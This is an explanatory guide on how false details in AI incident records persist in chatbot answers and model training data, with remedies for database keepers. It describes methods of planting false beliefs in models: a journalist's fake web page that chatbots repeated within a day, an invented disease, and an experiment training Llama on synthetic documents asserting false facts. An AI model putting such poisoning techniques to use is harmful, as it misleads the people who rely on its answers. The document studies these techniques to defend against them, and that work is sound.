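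Many governments have no system for reporting AI incidents. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Some official data, such as crash filings for automated vehicles, are public, and policy writers should use them before news-based databases. An official with access to confidential reports can ask the responsible authority what it holds. Everyone else should write "no publicly reported incidents" instead of "no incidents".

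## Keeping false details out of training data and chatbot answers

Someone who wants to know about an AI incident may ask a chatbot instead of opening the record. The chatbot's answer may include a false detail because the developer trained the model on text that contained it, or because the chatbot fetched a web page that contained it. A correction can fix fetched answers within days, but it doesn't change a model that has already been trained.

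### Trained text and fetched pages

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that store what it retains. Much of the text usually comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes the archive as one of the most important sources of training data. Common Crawl lists OLMo 2, a family of openly published models, among recent projects that still use its archive. The archive's managers deliberately do little to curate it, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, so each developer must decide what bad material to remove.

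A crawl saves each page as it was when the crawler visited. If a crawler saves an incident record on 10 June and an editor corrects the record on 20 June, the saved copy still contains the error, and a model trained on that copy months later may contain it too. The next crawl may pick up the corrected page, but it doesn't delete the earlier copy, so a developer who combines several crawls will train on both versions.

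A chatbot with web search sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from several of the resulting pages to its prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Once the search engine has indexed a corrected record, the chatbot can use it in its next answer. But the search may instead return a rewritten news story that nobody has corrected.

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how quickly fetched answers can change. On his little-visited personal website, he published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. On 25 February a commenter on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from another chatbot, Grok, that described the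 stunt and called the article "deliberately fake". Grok had probably found news coverage of it. This is an anecdote, and nobody recorded what Grok would have answered before the coverage appeared.

### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented error in training data is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique, but there is no vegetative kind. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and commented on it in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in several others. He suggested that scanning software had created the phrase by reading straight across two columns of a 1959 article, where "vegetative" was directly opposite "electron microscopy".

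Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to scans of two papers from the 1950s and found a second likely source in mistranslation from Farsi. The phrase appears in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When the publisher MDPI later corrected the phrase in one paper, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning", which supports the translation theory. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

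Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by having them continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one snippet, GPT-3.5's 17 most likely continuations all contained it. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source, but they couldn't confirm this because developers keep the details private. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* mentions Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers as other ways such phrases can get into models.

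The test shows that the models had stored the phrase, but not how often a chatbot would use it unprompted, because the snippets contained the words that come right before it. It also can't show that AI wrote any of the 22 papers. The first two appeared before GPT-3 came out in 2020, so GPT-3 can't be the source of the phrase in them. AI writing tools are a plausible reason for the later increase. Developers have since released many newer models, but nobody appears to have published the same test on them.

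The AI Incident Database's record of the case, Incident 1044, has several small faults of the kind an editor should look for. The English title, shown on the page for *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025), traces the phrase's emergence in papers to contaminated training data, although the editor correctly puts the scanning and translation errors first in a note. The French description names GPT-4, but Snoswell and colleagues named GPT-4o. The incident date is 15 April 2025, the day their article came out, but GPT-3 had learned the phrase years earlier.

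Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist had found, but Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". It later issued a correction. Neither the retraction nor the correction could change the models that had already learned the phrase.

### Whether chatbots recognise retracted papers

No study has tested whether chatbots notice corrections to incident records. The closest evidence comes from retracted scientific papers.

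In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested what three models retained from training by running them without web access. He gave GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether a journal had retracted them. All the retractions occurred at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and Thelwall chose papers that had received a lot of social media attention to give the models the best chance.

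GPT OSS recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). Their explanations were usually wrong even when the verdict was right. All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, when chance would have produced about one at most, so the training data clearly contained some information about retractions. For most of the papers, either it did not, or the models couldn't connect that information with the title and abstract. An incident at a small hospital would get far less coverage than any of these papers, so a model is even less likely to retain a correction to its record.

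When Thelwall gave the models the full text of papers from eight journals, they wrongly described a sound paper as retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. But some of those 55 included a detailed, invented retraction notice, which could harm an author if someone believed it.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools as people normally use them. Between June and September 2025, they questioned the tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, and whether and why it had been retracted. They asked every question twice.

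| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers included in an overview without a warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed when they repeated the question (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
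| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three tools, which are products for researchers, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them search their own stored databases, which may not include recent retractions. If so, an answer can be out of date even when the tool runs a search. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong, but the last question revealed that the paper had been retracted.

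In a third test, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned a retraction in 46 of its answers. For Grok 3, the figures were 69 and 32. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, but it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

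Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. The most recent check, in McIntosh and Agrawal's *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), is a single question. They asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, and it recommended a paper as peer-reviewed without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the version of ChatGPT. One answer can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the problem had not gone away.

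### What happens when developers train models on false statements

Retraction tests can't separate the effect of a false text from everything else in a model's training data. In a controlled experiment, researchers add the false text themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, using 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

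Afterwards, Llama's answers usually fit the false claim, even on related subjects such as safety rules in commercial kitchens. They mostly still did after the researchers told Llama that its recent training had been false, and when a second model argued with it for four turns. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were less stable.

The researchers also tested warnings by putting a disclaimer at the top of every document stating that it was false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both disclaimers weakened the influence of the most absurd claims but made little or no difference for plausible ones. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false, but training on them still changed its answers.

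One version of the experiment did prevent this. The researchers trained the model on conversations with instructions to pretend that the false claims were true. Without those instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that it learned the claims as part of a role. This is a clue about how training works, but web pages can't be rewritten as role-play.

The experiment's results for plausible claims are the relevant ones, because most errors in incident reports are plausible. For example, a report might say that a hospital's software cancelled appointments when it only delayed them. The quantity of text in the experiment is much less realistic, because a false detail about a local incident might appear in ten articles rather than 40,000. The experiment therefore can't show how likely a model is to learn one newspaper's misquotation. The case of "vegetative electron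 microscopy" suggests that a model may learn a rare phrase from far fewer copies, though nobody knows how many GPT-3's training data contained.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, with models that had only read the false fact in their prompt. The trained models kept to it better when challenged, and Slocum and colleagues found the same with Llama. Since a chatbot reads fetched pages in its prompt, an error from a fetched page should be easier to correct than one from training. But Llama had already learned the true version of most of these facts and could return to it, which a model that has never come across the hospital's statement could not do.

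### Remedies in the training data

Developers could remove withdrawn texts before training. For incident reports this is only a proposal, because nobody has measured how much it would help. Developers would need a list of withdrawn news articles, which doesn't exist, and they would also have to find copies of those articles. Searching for the newspaper's exact text would miss three of the nine articles that repeated the false claim about the imaginary hospital.

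| What the developer removes | False articles left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The page at the newspaper's address | 8 |
| Exact duplicates, keeping one copy | 4 |
| Every exact copy of the withdrawn story | 3 |

Filtering by keyword would catch the rewrites, but it would also remove texts that explain the error. A filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete Incident 1044 and, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, their own article.

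Some indirect evidence supports removing duplicates. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when training texts conflict, models tend to adopt the claim that appears more often, so fewer copies of an error should weaken it. But in their own experiments, varied documents spread a false claim to related subjects better than paraphrases of a single text did, so the rewrites that deduplication misses may do the most damage. Software that removes near-duplicates may also treat two versions of a page as the same text when the only difference is that "cancelled" has become "delayed", and keep the wrong one. Keeping the newest version would avoid this.

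Slocum and colleagues' findings on disclaimers suggest that attaching a correction to a false text is a weak way to keep a model from learning the error in training. But their documents repeated the false claim at length below the warning. They didn't test a page on which an editor had replaced the false sentence with a true one, and a model can't learn the error from a page that no longer contains it.

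Machine-readable status labels, such as a "withdrawn" field in a page's metadata, would let developers filter pages automatically. This too is only a proposal, and it would work only if the software reads the field before discarding it. Thelwall's program for turning papers into plain text, for example, kept the title, abstract and main text but dropped the metadata, so it would have kept a status written in the title but might have lost one stored in a separate field.

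### Remedies in chatbot answers and trained models

Thelwall's study also accidentally tested labels in the text itself. Three papers in his set of supposedly sound articles turned out to be retracted, with titles that began "RETRACTED:". When the three models received the full texts, they gave the right answer in eight of nine cases. The sample is tiny, but they were right for only 12% to 18% of retracted papers without such a label. A clear label seems to help a model that reads the page while answering, even though labels had little effect in training.

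A warning in a paper's text isn't always enough to stop chatbots from repeating false information, as the invented disease bixonimania shows. The medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made it up to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates the first blog posts about it to 15 March 2024 and two fake papers to 26 April and 6 May. One included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy". The results stated that "this entire paper is made up" (Stokel-Walker, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, 2026). Yet Smithsonian Magazine reports that ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes. A chatbot that receives only part of a paper can miss a warning in another part, so the title and opening are the safest places for a warning.

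Chatbots could also prefer the newest version of a page to older copies of it. The poor results of the research tools fit this idea, but Labenbacher and colleagues could not establish the cause. No one has tested whether ranking newer pages higher reduces errors about corrected incidents. Preferring the newest version of the same page makes more sense than favoring recent pages in general, which could increase errors because a careless rewrite is often newer than the corrected record.

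Changing a trained model is much harder than changing a page. Slocum and colleagues tried inserting false facts with AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights to replace one fact with another. It often changed one aspect of a claim but left related answers as they were. Correcting an error might be somewhat easier than inserting a false fact, but a developer would still have to make every related answer agree.

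*Unlearning* is further training or editing meant to remove a piece of knowledge from a model. None of the studies above tested it on false details from the news. Even if it worked, it wouldn't supply the true version, so the model might guess when asked about the event. Developers could instead train the model on many documents that give the correct account, which worked well for false claims. Nobody has shown that this works for corrections to incident records, and few developers would produce thousands of documents to fix one detail about a hospital.

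### A procedure for database keepers

Database keepers can't control how developers train models, but they can make it easy to find the corrected version of a record and discard the old one.

1. **Put the status in the text and the metadata.** The correction date in a record's description should also appear in its metadata. If editors withdraw a record, its title should begin with "WITHDRAWN:".
2. **Keep the page at its old address.** Existing links and search results will then lead to the correction. Editors should update every language version at the same time.
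3. **Ask crawlers to skip old versions.** Version histories and withdrawn reports have to preserve false text, and a label may not stop a model from learning it. A standard file on the website can ask crawlers to leave those pages out, though some will ignore it. People can still open them.
4. **Date each snapshot.** The date belongs inside the file as well as in its name, because people rename files.
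5. **Include each changed record's address in the change feed.** Developers can then discard any copy of a page that a crawler saved before its correction.
6. **Test several chatbots.** An editor asks the same questions before and after the correction, with web search on and, where possible, off.

The tests take time, so they make sense only for material errors in records that many people use. Each question should go into a new conversation, because an earlier answer can influence a later one. The question shouldn't contain the false detail, so "What did the tool do?" is better than "Why did the tool cancel appointments?", which invites the wrong answer.

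Repeating a question matters because a chatbot's answers vary. If it gives the false version half the time, five runs will all be correct only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If it gives the false version one time in five, all five will be correct about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so five runs can miss an occasional error.

### A sample test sheet

The sheet below shows made-up results for one chatbot and the imaginary hospital's record, which an editor corrected on 20 June 2026. The editor asked each question five times per round and noted the chatbot's version and every page it cited.

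| Question | Right answer | Error to look for | 19 June, search on | 27 June, search on | 27 June, search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the hospital's AI scheduling tool do in March 2026? | Delayed forty appointments | Cancelled them | 4 false, 1 right | 1 false, 4 right | 5 "don't know" |
| What did the chief executive say about it? | The system pushed appointments back, and some patients got no letter | "Cancelled" or "nobody was told" | 5 false | 3 false, 2 right | 5 "don't know" |
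| Has anyone corrected an account of this event? | Yes, the database did on 20 June | No | Not asked | 2 false, 3 right | 5 "don't know" |
| How many appointments did it affect? | Forty | Any other number | 5 right | 5 right | 5 "don't know" |

The last question is a control, because the correction didn't change its answer. It shows that the chatbot could find the event in both searches. The correction may have reduced false answers to the first question, but a model update during the same week could also explain the drop. Asking about a similar record that nobody had changed would help to separate these explanations.

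The false quotation attributed to the chief executive still appears in three out of five answers. The editor should open the pages cited in those answers. If the pages are rewrites of the newspaper's story, the editor can ask their publishers to correct them, since further changes to the database's own page are unlikely to help.

The model's answers with search off suggest that it learned nothing about the event in training, perhaps because its training data ended before March. A later model could still learn the false version from an old web crawl, so the editor should repeat the search-off questions whenever the developer releases a new model.
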